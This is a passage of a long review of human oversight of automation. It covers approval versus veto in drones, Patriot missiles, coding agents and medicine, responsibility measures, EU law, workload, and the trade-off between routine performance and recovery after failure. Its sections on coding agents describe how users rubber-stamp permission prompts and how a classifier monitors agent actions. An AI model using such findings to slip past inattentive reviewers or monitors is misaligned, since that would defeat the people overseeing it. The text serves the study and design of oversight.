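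Advice helped surprisingly little, given that the drones' labels were equally accurate in all three assisted arrangements. One reason may be that participants given advice still had to pick the label from a menu, which one said "still feels like manual". The wording may also have mattered, since the message said that the drone "thinks" a soldier is an enemy under advice, but that it had "marked" him as one under consent. Participants took the most photos of their own under advice, which Rebensky and colleagues treated as a sign of distrust. If people doubt an opinion more readily than a finished label, part of the gain from consent came from participants questioning the drones less.

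The drones missed two of the 26 targets on each mission and mislabelled two of the 24 they found. Without human correction, they would have labelled 22 of 26 correctly, or 85%. If the accuracy figures in the table are out of all 26, people who did the labelling themselves did about as well as the drones would have alone, and people under consent or veto got about one more target right per mission.

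Rebensky and colleagues recommend consent because participants under veto left the most wrong labels uncorrected and found the fewest missed targets. They also cite a 2002 experiment with simulated drones by Ruff and colleagues, in which consent gave the largest performance gains. Their preference is reasonable, but their own experiment supports it only weakly. They report no significance test for the uncorrected labels, and the difference between one wrong route and two is too small to count as evidence. They also excluded six people as outliers because of their trust ratings or the number of photos they took. Someone who trusts the drones far more than average is especially likely to let the drones' mistakes through under veto.

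The drone experiment also set no time limit for a veto. Participants could correct a label whenever they had time, so we can learn little from it about what people do when they have only a few seconds to object.

### Fifteen seconds to object

Mary Cummings, a former US Navy pilot who studies how people supervise automated systems, used the Patriot as one case in a 2004 article on automation bias in time-critical decision aids. The Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. It can be set to launch only when an operator authorises it, or to launch unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. According to Cummings, the operators had about fifteen seconds to veto a launch, their displays were confusing and often wrong, and they had too little training on a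 very complex system.

An operator with fifteen seconds to veto a decision has hardly enough time to find out that a computer has mistaken a friendly aircraft for a missile. Operators who cannot check the decision can only trust the system every time or object at random, so the veto adds almost nothing to full automation. But requiring approval creates a risk for a missile crew that a hospital ward seldom faces. If the object really is a missile aimed at the battery and nobody approves in time, the system holds fire and everyone there can be killed.

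Cummings concluded that high levels of automation are a poor choice in time-critical settings where conditions keep changing and the system cannot be perfectly reliable. She preferred to automate the repetitive work and give operators an active part in the decision. But designers usually choose veto because time is short, so her advice works only if they can gain time elsewhere, for instance by having the system identify aircraft much earlier or by blocking launches along routes that friendly aircraft use.

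In 2006 she also warned that a screen presenting a lethal decision as a routine click can become a "moral buffer", which lets the operator feel that the computer made the choice.

### Approving what an AI agent does

Software developers now face the choice between approval and veto many times a day. A coding agent edits files and runs commands on the developer's computer. If it asks permission before each command, the developer works under approval, because no command runs until she agrees.

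Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, studied how much control developers are willing to give up. They surveyed 448 Microsoft developers, who described in their own words what they wanted AI to do in their work over the next one to three years and what they did not want it to handle. Three language models sorted the 1,535 answers onto a five-level scale adapted from Endsley and Kiris, placing each at the highest level the developer would accept. Two researchers sorted a sample by hand and agreed closely with the models.

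The median answer was approval, and about 74% of answers went no further than that. Another 10% accepted veto and 16% accepted full automation. Veto may have been less popular than full automation because the survey never offered it as an option, and few people would think of a right to object unprompted. The scale also differs from Endsley's, where approval means that the system decides and the person concurs. Here the developer still decides while the AI produces the work. The 74% therefore includes many people who want to read and edit code that an AI has drafted, which is a more active role than clicking "yes".

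For design, planning, mentoring and communication, the median level of automation developers accepted was suggestions only. They accepted more automation for testing and security than for coding. The more accountable they felt for a task, the less willing they were to let AI produce the work at all. One developer explained that approving something "puts my name on it". Their willingness to go from approval to veto depended on other factors, and was lower for tasks they identified with and higher for tasks that demanded a lot of mental effort. The finding about mental effort is a little worrying, because such tasks often take a lot of effort to check too.

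These are stated preferences at one company that encourages the use of AI. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports what users of its coding agent, Claude Code, actually do. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the agent's work between the user's instruction and its next stop.

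Anthropic interprets this as a change of method. New users check each action beforehand, while experienced users watch and step in when something goes wrong, which is closer to veto. It argues that good oversight requires being in a position to intervene, and that approving every action is unnecessary. The rise in interruptions suggests that experienced users are still watching. But a user who has switched off approvals can no longer correct the agent by rejecting a command, so some corrections that would have been rejections now appear as interruptions. Few interruptions resemble an operator stopping a dangerous launch. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

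Six months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. That rate alone does not show carelessness, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve most of them too. But users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before it starts. A plan is a single document about the whole task, while hundreds of permission requests can arrive in the middle of other work.

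Anthropic also tested more directly whether people check requests before approving them. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier that judges whether each action is safe blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

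The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and had no project of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than they would be at home. They also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Even so, the drop from 17% to 5% fits what one would expect when someone answers the same question fifty times.

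The testers stopped six dangerous commands that the classifier let through. According to the published counts, human approval and the classifier together would have blocked 943 of 1,053 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

In August 2026 Anthropic made the classifier the default for individual and team subscribers. It now reviews each action, and Claude Code returns to manual approval only after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Users can still interrupt, so for most actions they now have a veto with no countdown instead of approving each one. Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves when a change affects critical systems in use. The testers' results suggest that this advice will work only if such reviews are rare enough for people to take them seriously.

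### Measuring the person's share

Counting extra commands stopped is one way to measure what a person contributes. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a more general measure, based on the same bits of information that Sheridan used for advice. It compares how uncertain an observer is about the outcome before and after learning what the system recommended. If the recommendation lets the observer predict the outcome with certainty, the person contributed nothing, and if it leaves the observer as uncertain as before, the person determined the outcome alone.

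For a system that gives a recommendation Y and a person who then takes an action X, the person's share is

H(X|Y) / H(X) = (H(X,Y) − H(Y)) / H(X).

H(X) is the entropy of the action, −Σ p log₂ p, which measures how uncertain the action is before anyone knows the recommendation. H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once the recommendation is known, and H(X,Y) is the entropy of the two together. The share runs from 0 to 1. (The expanded formula in the pair's later article has H(X) in place of H(Y) in the numerator, which is a misprint.)

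Take a system that recommends "yes" and "no" equally often, and a doctor who follows either recommendation 95% of the time. Her actions are also half "yes" and half "no", so H(X) is 1 bit. Once the recommendation is known, the remaining uncertainty is

−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.070 + 0.216 ≈ 0.29 bits.

Her share is therefore about 29%. If she follows the system 99% of the time, about 0.08 bits remain.

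| How often the doctor follows the system | Uncertainty left, of 1 bit |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.72 |
| 90% | 0.47 |
| 95% | 0.29 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0 |

Douer and Meyer use the measure to predict how much a sensible person ought to contribute. In their example, a weapon classifies objects as targets or non-targets, and an operator authorises or aborts each attack. The prediction depends mainly on how well the operator and the weapon can each tell targets from non-targets. If the operator and the designers have the same priorities, her share should fall below 20% when the weapon is more than twice as good at this as she is, and close to zero when it is more than three times as good, even though she formally has the final word. They conclude that a rule requiring a person to be involved does not ensure that the person has a meaningful influence on the decision.

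Approval and veto can get the same score in this model because it leaves out time and assumes that the operator always reaches a decision. The model therefore understates the difference between them. In the ward example, the doctor missed 30% of the messages, and in those cases the default determined what the patient received.

The measure also does not reflect whether the person's decisions are right. Suppose software is right 95% of the time, with its mistakes divided equally between "yes" and "no". One doctor overrides it in exactly the 5% of cases where it is wrong, and all her decisions are right. Another overrides it in a random 5% of cases, and 90.5% of his decisions are right, which is worse than the software alone. Both have a share of 29%. A doctor who carefully checks every recommendation and agrees each time scores 0, and so does one who always does the opposite of what the software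 recommends.

The result also depends on how the system's output is described. A coding agent that asks for permission always recommends running the command. Knowing this removes none of the uncertainty about the developer's answer, so H(X|Y) equals H(X), and a developer who approves 97% of requests gets a share of 100%. A sensible figure would require counting the choice of command, which the agent made, as part of the outcome.

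Random or misguided deviation also occurs in practice. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, had 60 students play quality inspectors. Each student judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was faulty, while a red or green light showed a system's classification. The judgement was easy for half the students and hard for the other half, and every student worked with both an accurate system and a less accurate one.

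| Student's own accuracy | System's accuracy | Best share for the student | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 69% | 77% |
| Low | High | 12% | 46% |
| High | Low | 87% | 85% |
| High | High | 47% | 60% |

The less accurate students contributed far more than they should have when they worked with the accurate system. They would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the light. A regulator who saw only the 46% might correctly conclude that they had real control over the process, but would not see that their control made the results worse. This is a problem for any legal standard that measures human involvement by a minimum share, although a very low share is still a useful warning sign.

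The measure is an average over many decisions, so it suits a designer comparing systems but not an investigator looking at one accident. A person who lets ten thousand sound decisions through and stops one disastrous one has a share close to zero, though her presence may still have been worthwhile. Douer and Meyer also describe an approach for single events, which gives a person a responsibility of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have had to be different for her action to decide the outcome. If a dose needs two signatures and three doctors sign, one of the others would have had to refuse for any given doctor's signature to matter, so each has a responsibility of 1/2. But the formula leaves out probabilities, and a machine's recommendation is hard to count as one more signature when it has influenced all the others.

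### "Human in the loop" and the law

Companies and governments often answer worries about automated decisions by promising a "human in the loop". *Humanwashing* compares this with greenwashing, because the phrase makes a system sound safe without disclosing what the person does. The article adds that some rights under European data protection law apply only to fully automated decisions, so an organisation may avoid them by pointing to a person somewhere in the process. It also cites Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms and public policy, who argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight let public agencies adopt flawed algorithms and escape accountability for the harm. *Humanwashing* suggests asking what effect the person has and what evidence there is for it. The phrase is more meaningful in military usage, where "in the loop" at least means that nothing happens unless a person acts.

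The incentive comes from Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when a person explicitly consents, but even then they can demand that a human intervene. European data protection authorities said in guidance that a token gesture does not count as human involvement, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

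On 7 December 2023 the EU Court of Justice applied Article 22 to a system that only gave advice. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates a score for how likely someone is to repay a loan and sells it to banks. A lender refused a woman credit after receiving her score. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, the agency gave her only a general explanation and called the details a trade secret. It also argued that only the lender had made a decision.

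The Court disagreed in case C-634/21. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that had referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. The judges were also concerned that applicants would be less protected if only the bank's refusal counted. An applicant could ask the bank for its reasons, but the bank does not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores, and SCHUFA would not be bound by the duty to explain automated decisions.

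The ruling means that a system can rank as advisory on every human-factors scale and still count in law as having decided, depending on how its users behave. The Court gave no figure for "strongly", and an average such as Douer and Meyer's could hide strong reliance on the score for some applicants. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan, and 100 of them have low scores. The bank refuses 97 of those 100, and it also refuses 270 of the other 900 after looking at their incomes. Over all applicants, the bank's share is 86%. But for the people with low scores, who are the ones who need the protection, the score leaves only 0.19 bits of uncertainty about the bank's answer.

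Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those used in credit scoring and recruitment, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias.

Approval and veto can both satisfy these requirements, because the law does not specify what should happen when the person stays silent. For systems that identify people from a distance, for instance by their faces, it does require at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Separate verification matters because Skitka's pairs of students, who looked at the same aid together, caught no more of its errors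 than students working alone.

A provider could meet the rest of Article 14 with a clear manual, a warning about automation bias and a stop button. The testers who approved dangerous commands had most of what they needed to refuse them. A lender could use software that meets Article 14, which concerns what a person is able to do, and still fail the SCHUFA test, which concerns what people do in practice, if its staff almost never depart from the score.

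The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026 according to The National Law Review, postponed them. The start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

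## Workload: effort saved on the task and effort added by checking

A person who is allowed to overrule a system can catch its mistakes only if she has the time and attention to look for them. Automation should give her more of both by doing some of her work, but it also adds new tasks, so a higher level of automation can leave her with as much to do as before.

An automatic drug pump saves the nurse from measuring the patient's blood pressure, working out a new flow rate and typing it in. But she has to supervise the pump, which includes working out why it has raised the dose and checking its reading against the patient. Most of the steps the pump removes are routine and easy to see, but most of the new ones are mental, so someone timing her visible tasks would miss them.

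How much work a system adds depends partly on the stage it automates. In a 2006 study using a task based on air traffic control, Kaber and others found that automation reduced workload most when it gathered information or carried out actions. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson suggest in *Impact of Automation* that one reason may be that when a system analyses the situation or chooses what to do, operators keep making their own decisions to compare with the system's. Kaber and Endsley's students may have been overloaded in this way when they and the computer both generated options.

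### Too much work and too little

People with more to do than they can manage skip things, and checking is easy to skip because the omission has no immediate effect. A nurse with four patients getting worse at once will confirm the pump's new rate without reading the chart, and if the rate is wrong, she has made a commission error. The people who missed engine faults while steering and managing fuel were also short of attention.

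Too little work causes errors more slowly than too much work does. The person's attention drifts, and she has to catch up before she can take over. Taking tasks away would help a nurse with four patients, but it would make this problem worse for a nurse whose pump has needed nothing for three hours.

One system can cause both problems. Some cockpit automation adds work at take-off and removes it during the cruise, a pattern researchers call clumsy automation.

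### Signallers and a closed platform

Railway signallers decide which route each train takes and which goes first through a junction. Balfe and colleagues tested six signallers, all with at least five years' experience in a large London signal box, on the railway's training simulator. Each worked through the same half-hour of the timetable at three levels of automation. At the lowest level, they set every route themselves. At the middle level, they could fix a path for every arriving train to follow, but had to cancel it to send a train elsewhere. At the highest level, software read the timetable, set the routes and settled conflicts between trains.

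After fifteen minutes the experimenters closed a platform at a busy station. The signallers rated their workload aloud every two minutes, on a scale from 1 to 9.

| | Manual | Fixed paths | Automatic route setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload before the closure | 4.40 | 3.31 | 1.77 |
| Workload after the closure | 5.52 | 4.37 | 3.69 |
| Rise | 25% | 32% | 108% |
| Time using the trackerball, average per 15 minutes | 389 s | 185 s | 108 s |
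| Time sitting back and watching, average per 15 minutes | 22 s | 236 s | 365 s |
| Score against the timetable, whole half-hour | 75% | 82% | 85% |

More automation meant less work both before and after the closure. But workload more than doubled for signallers with automatic route setting, who had been sitting back and now had to get involved in routing trains around the platform. (The article describes this rise as over 200%, apparently because 3.69 is 208% of 1.77.)

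The software itself created some of their new work. Signallers can put a reminder on a signal, which stops anyone from setting a route through it. All three conditions required reminders around the closed platform, but signallers spent about 14 seconds per quarter-hour on them with automatic route setting and only 2 or 3 seconds otherwise. They were using a safety device to keep the software from sending trains where they did not want them. The fixed paths also raised workload for the first few minutes, while the signallers set them up.

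The signallers were experts using a system they knew from their jobs, which makes the result more convincing than most laboratory findings on workload. But there were only six of them, and the experimenters chose a mild disruption with few phone calls and no difficult rules. The simulator gave one score for the whole half-hour, so the signallers' performance after the closure is unknown. In earlier interviews by some of the same researchers, signallers indicated that automation reduced their physical work but might have increased their mental work, because they had to anticipate what it would do. This extra mental work may matter more in a real disruption, which can last for hours.

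### Drivers who supervise the car

Many new cars can steer and control their speed, but the driver must keep watching and be ready to take over. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants, about half of them on real roads and half in simulators. The table gives the differences from manual driving in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

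| Measure | Difference | With automation |
|---|---|---|
| Workload, all measures | 0.04 | no reliable change |
| Workload, from responses to a signal | 0.13 | slightly higher |
| Workload, from heart rate, brain activity and similar | 0.03 | no reliable change |
| Workload, from drivers' ratings | 0.23 | lower, but not reliably |
| Looking away from the road | 0.51 | more |
| Side activities, in simulators (3 samples) | 0.76 | more |
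| Side activities, on real roads (7 samples) | 0.11 | no reliable change |

The average for workload is close to zero partly because the measures disagree. In one of the studies, by Stapel and colleagues, 16 drivers responded more slowly to a signal when the car was driving, which normally indicates a higher workload. Yet those who were used to the system rated the drive as less work. Vasta and Biondi warn that disengaged people can also respond slowly, so the signal test alone cannot show whether a driver is busy or disengaged.

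They explain the glances by self-regulation. People with too little to do look for something to occupy them, as drivers do when they pick up a phone at a red light. This would also explain why workload did not fall, because a driver who fills the spare capacity ends up with about as much to do as before. Drivers rated automated driving as clearly less work in studies that gave them a second task in both modes (0.58), but hardly any different in studies without one (0.06). Automation seems to free some capacity, but drivers notice it mainly when they have something else to use it for.

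Supervising the automation may also explain some of the glances. Drivers looked more at the instrument panel, where a car typically shows what its automation is doing. But they also looked more at things off the road unrelated to driving (0.40).

The finding about glances is the most reliable of the three. Vasta and Biondi found signs that journals had favoured positive results on workload and side activities, but not on glances. The evidence on side activities is weak because it comes from three simulator samples. The standardised figures don't show how long the glances lasted, which is important for safety. US guidelines treat a task as distracting if it takes a driver's eyes off the road for more than two seconds at a time.

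### Half-automatic control of a robot

Moving up one level of automation can remove the easy part of a job and leave the tiring part. In *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues, 2026), 30 healthy adults controlled simulated kitchen robots without using their hands, as people with severe paralysis might. Working in pairs, they had ten minutes to get the right food and drink onto a table.

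At the lowest level, participants steered the robot with their eyes, looked at an object to select it, and chose an action by imagining moving their left or right hand, which scalp electrodes detected. Under shared control, they only had to look at a destination and the robot drove there, but they still selected each object and action. Under full automation, they chose a meal and a drink by imagined movement, and the robot did everything else.

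| | Lowest level | Shared control | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent giving commands | 250 s | 143 s | 17 s |
| Successful trials, of 15 | 2 | 12 | 10 |

Shared control cut the time spent on commands by 43%, but workload, measured with the NASA-TLX questionnaire, did not fall significantly (p = 0.33). Full automation reduced workload significantly compared with both other levels. A likely reason is that shared control reduced the steering by eye, which took time but wasn't very hard, and kept the imagined movements, which participants found tiring. With 30 people, the experiment could also have missed a small reduction in workload.

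The condition with the lowest workload did not have the most successes. The software recognised the imagined movement only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Under full automation no trial ran out of time, so the five failures must have been wrong orders. Under shared control a misread movement mattered less, because the participant had already picked the object by eye. The difference between 12 and 10 successes is too small to be reliable, and Douglas and colleagues note that a different way of ordering could change it. Participants generally preferred full automation for routine tasks, but wanted more feedback and a way to intervene, which would have added back some of the work.

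### How long people spend reviewing AI output

Language models write so quickly that reviewing their drafts can become most of the remaining work. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 tasks that 16 developers did in projects they knew well. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

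Screen recordings showed that developers using AI wrote less code and searched less, but spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, 4% waiting for it, and additional time writing instructions. For a task that would take 100 minutes by hand and took 119 with AI, that is roughly 11 minutes of reviewing and 5 of waiting. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) cites this trial for the claim that checking and correcting AI work often takes longer than doing the task manually. The recordings don't establish that, since reviewing was one of several activities that added time. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, which may be why it felt faster even though it was slower.

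AI tools have improved since the trial. METR (2026), the research group that ran it, found in a follow-up that ten of the original developers now took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because 30 to 50% of developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. It also had trouble measuring time, because developers worked on something else while an agent ran.

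Saving a developer time can also create work for a colleague. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that aimed to double its output with AI. The number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews, grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
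|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number he approved without comment roughly doubled. This suggests that the company's capacity for careful review was fairly fixed, and that the extra code was mostly approved without it. When people did review AI-written changes, these took about 20% longer from first review to acceptance than other changes of similar size by the same author. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, but that measure does not capture slower damage, such as code that nobody understands.

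Developers report a similar shift. In the survey in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), 82% said they spent less time writing code. Reviewing was the only one of six tasks for which the average answer showed no saving.

AI scribes in medicine are a more favourable example. They listen to a consultation and draft the note, which the doctor then corrects. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, a simulation of primary care, found that documentation took up 36.3% of the visit without a scribe and 11.2% with one, including editing time. The visit was not significantly shorter. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, a study of patient records, found that doctors spent 254 seconds per patient on notes without a scribe and 173 with one.

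Other comparisons find smaller savings. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* reports that in a group of 3,442 physicians, the time per note fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes among scribe users and from 5.0 to 4.7 among non-users, so the scribe may have saved about 12 seconds per note. A scribe's draft is fairly easy to check because the doctor has just had the conversation. But she will notice a wrong dose more readily than a missing symptom, since nothing in the note points to the omission.

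Some people barely check the system's output. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) measured the time between generating a cover letter with an AI tool and submitting it with a job application. The average time was under a minute for 68% of the weaker writers and 51% of the stronger ones.

### When checking costs more than doing

Suppose a task takes H minutes by hand, checking an AI's draft of it takes R minutes, and a share w of the drafts is good enough to use. Someone who checks every draft and redoes the bad ones from scratch spends R + (1 − w)H minutes on average, plus the short wait for the draft. She saves time only if w is greater than R/H.

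In OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on professional tasks, experts reported that a task took them 404 minutes on average, and graders needed about 109 minutes to assess a model's output. Using the model therefore saves time overall if more than 27% of its drafts are usable. If checking took 80% as long as doing the task, more than 80% of the drafts would have to be usable.

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calculates from the same figures that GPT-5 could make this work at most 3.6 times faster if an expert reviews every output, even if every output were perfect. With the model's actual failures, the speedup was between 1.12 and 1.39 times, depending on whether the expert redid a failed task herself or asked the model again. OpenAI had announced that models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster, but that figure leaves out the review. The inputs are approximate because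 the experts estimated their own times and a grader may read more carefully than a busy colleague.

A person can also check less, and Lijo models how much checking is worthwhile. In his example, a worker needs five minutes on average to find a mistake when there is one and ten to repair it, while a missed mistake takes up ten hours of someone's time later. Checking then saves time overall only if more than about 0.85% of drafts contain a mistake. The table applies his formulas to a worker who knows the error rate and to one who thinks it is a tenth of its true value.

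| Drafts with a mistake | Checking time, if she knows the rate | Mistakes that get through | Checking time, if she trusts too much | Mistakes that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 min | 0.85% | 0.8 min | 8.5% |
| 2% | 4.3 min | 0.85% | none | 2% |
| 0.5% | none | 0.5% | none | 0.5% |

When the drafts' error rate falls from 10% to 2%, a worker who knows the rate saves eight minutes per draft but lets through just as many mistakes, because she checks less as the drafts improve. At the 10% rate, a worker who trusts the drafts too much appears about 12 minutes faster, but the mistakes she misses take up so much of other people's time that the total time is 33.5 minutes longer.

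This model comes from one independent researcher, whose only experiment used an AI as the reviewer. The exact figures depend on his assumption about how quickly people find mistakes, but the conclusion that too much trust makes work faster and worse does not. Real workers also seldom know the error rate. The junior developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) followed a simpler rule of giving a task to AI only if they could check the result.

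That rule also makes sense in Lijo's model, where easier checking reduces both uncaught mistakes and total time, while a more accurate AI mainly saves time. For a scribe, this could mean linking each line of the note to the moment in the recording it came from, so a doctor who doubts a dose can listen to five seconds of the conversation instead of trying to remember it.

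## The trade-off between routine performance and recovery from failure

Someone who checks an AI's drafts less carefully as they improve saves time on the good ones but is less likely to catch a bad one. Human-factors researchers expect a similar trade-off whenever a machine takes over more of a job. Routine performance, which is how well the person and machine do together while the machine works, should improve. Return-to-manual performance, which is how well the person does when the machine stops working and they have to take over, should get worse. Wickens and his colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying about trees, "the higher they are, the harder they fall."

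A nurse who works out every dose change herself has a harder night shift than a nurse whose pump does it. But if both pumps fail, the first nurse already knows the patient's current dose, how fast it has been rising and what she meant to do next, while the second has to find this out as the patient's blood pressure falls.

In a 2021 talk for NASA, Wickens said that automation helps but can fail, and that people may then respond poorly because they have lost situation awareness. A higher degree of automation, he said, increases both the benefit and the problem after a failure. He thought designers could reduce the problem without giving up the benefit by making the automation's workings visible, and asked whether this would be "a free lunch".

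### Eighteen experiments turned into ranks

Individual experiments, such as the car-navigation task and the game with moving boxes, had given conflicting answers. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined 18 experiments that had each compared at least two degrees of automation. They could not average effect sizes, which the original articles rarely reported, so they used ranks instead. In each experiment, manual work got rank 0, the lowest degree of automation got rank 1, and each higher degree got the next rank. They then ranked the same conditions by their results, treating two conditions as tied unless their results differed by a statistically significant amount.

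Kendall's tau measures how well two such rankings agree. It compares every possible pair of conditions. A pair is concordant if the more automated condition also has the higher score, and discordant if it has the lower score. If all the conditions differ in automation, the version of tau that corrects for ties is

τ = (C − D) / √(N × U),

where C and D are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs, N is the number of all pairs and U is the number of pairs whose scores are not tied. Tau is 1 if every step up in automation raises the score, −1 if every step lowers it, and 0 if there is no consistent direction.

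Suppose that, across Endsley and Kiris's five levels, people who had worked manually recovered best after the failure, people at the three intermediate levels tied, and people under full automation recovered worst. Of the ten pairs of levels, three are tied and seven are discordant, so τ = −7/√(10 × 7) = −0.84, which is the value Onnasch and her colleagues list for this experiment.

They averaged the values across experiments for each kind of result. The counts below show in how many experiments the measure rose, stayed about the same or fell as automation increased.

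| Measure | Experiments | Rose | No clear change | Fell | Average τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 12 | 3 | 1 | +0.51 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 | −0.34 |
| Second task, while the automation worked | 8 | 3 | 5 | 0 | +0.29 |
| Second task, after it failed | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Workload, by people's own ratings | 12 | 2 | 4 | 6 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | 2 | 4 | 5 | −0.29 |

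The averages are all in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts, except the one for the second task after a failure, which only three experiments measured. The benefit in routine work is the best supported, with a single exception in a six-participant study of drone routing by Calhoun and colleagues.

The evidence for the drawbacks is weaker. Onnasch and her colleagues tested each average against zero, but only in the direction they had predicted. This gave p-values of 0.03 for the fall in return-to-manual performance and 0.049 for the fall in awareness. Allowing for an effect in either direction would double both. For workload the article reports a p-value of 0.056, but its t statistic of −1.28 from 12 experiments corresponds to about 0.11 on the same test.

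The table gives values for both routine performance and recovery in eight experiments. In four of them, more automation improved routine performance and worsened recovery. In three others, it improved routine performance without harming recovery, and in the last, both values are zero. Onnasch and her colleagues see strong support for the trade-off because routine performance has the higher value in seven of the eight experiments, but it can have the higher value without any loss in recovery.

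### What a rank leaves out

Ranks record the direction of a difference but not its size. If nurses recover half a second later with one pump than with another, and the experiment is large enough to make this significant, it counts as much as a delay of five minutes. A five-minute delay in a small experiment may count as a tie. Onnasch and her colleagues recognise that this could have made them underestimate some trends.

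Giving manual work a rank also mixes the question of whether automation helps at all with the question of whether more automation helps more. Suppose an experiment compares a nurse working by hand, a nurse with dose advice and a nurse with an automatic pump. If both aids beat manual work by the same amount, two of the three pairs are concordant and one is tied, so τ is 2/√(3 × 2) = 0.82. If the advice is useless and only the automatic pump helps, τ is also 0.82. A hospital choosing between the advice and the pump would want to know which of these had happened.

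The average for situation awareness, −0.29, also combines direct tests such as SAGAT with errors of omission and commission, which Onnasch and her colleagues took as signs that people had not understood the situation. But people may also follow wrong advice because they trust the system more than themselves, even when they understand the situation. The average therefore partly measures automation bias.

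They also looked for conditions that might strengthen or weaken the trade-off. They saw no difference between students and experts, between having one task and several, or between ways of displaying the automated process. With so few experiments, they could easily have missed a real effect.

### The boundary between analysing and choosing

Six of the experiments compared systems that only gather or analyse information with systems that also select an action. In these six, the average τ was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for return-to-manual performance, compared with +0.51 and −0.34 overall. Onnasch and her colleagues concluded that people become much more vulnerable to failures once a system moves from analysing information to choosing actions.

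They explained this with the generation effect, a finding from memory research that people remember what they produce themselves better than what they only read. Endsley and Kiris gave a similar explanation, that people who are given an answer think less about the evidence.

The −0.90 for return-to-manual performance is based on only two of the six experiments, one published by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey in 2011 (−1) and one by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch in 2012 (−0.82). The same three researchers ran both, and two of them also wrote the meta-analysis. The other four experiments contribute only to the figure for routine performance, where the values in the table average +0.74, not +0.68.

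Those two experiments also account for much of the overall decline in recovery performance under higher automation. The seven others that measured recovery have an average τ of only −0.17 (p ≈ 0.14 on the same one-sided test). Without the Berlin experiments, the meta-analysis would have had no reliable evidence that higher automation harms recovery.

Three of the other four experiments give the boundary some support, though from a different kind of failure. In these experiments, by Crocoll and Coury, by Sarter and Schroeder, and by Rovira and her colleagues, wrong advice did more damage when it recommended an action than when it described the situation. The results do not contribute to the −0.90 because return-to-manual performance covers only complete breakdowns, and here the aid gave wrong advice but did not break down. They are still better evidence for the boundary than the correlation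 usually quoted for it.

### Why the authors reject "medium levels are best"

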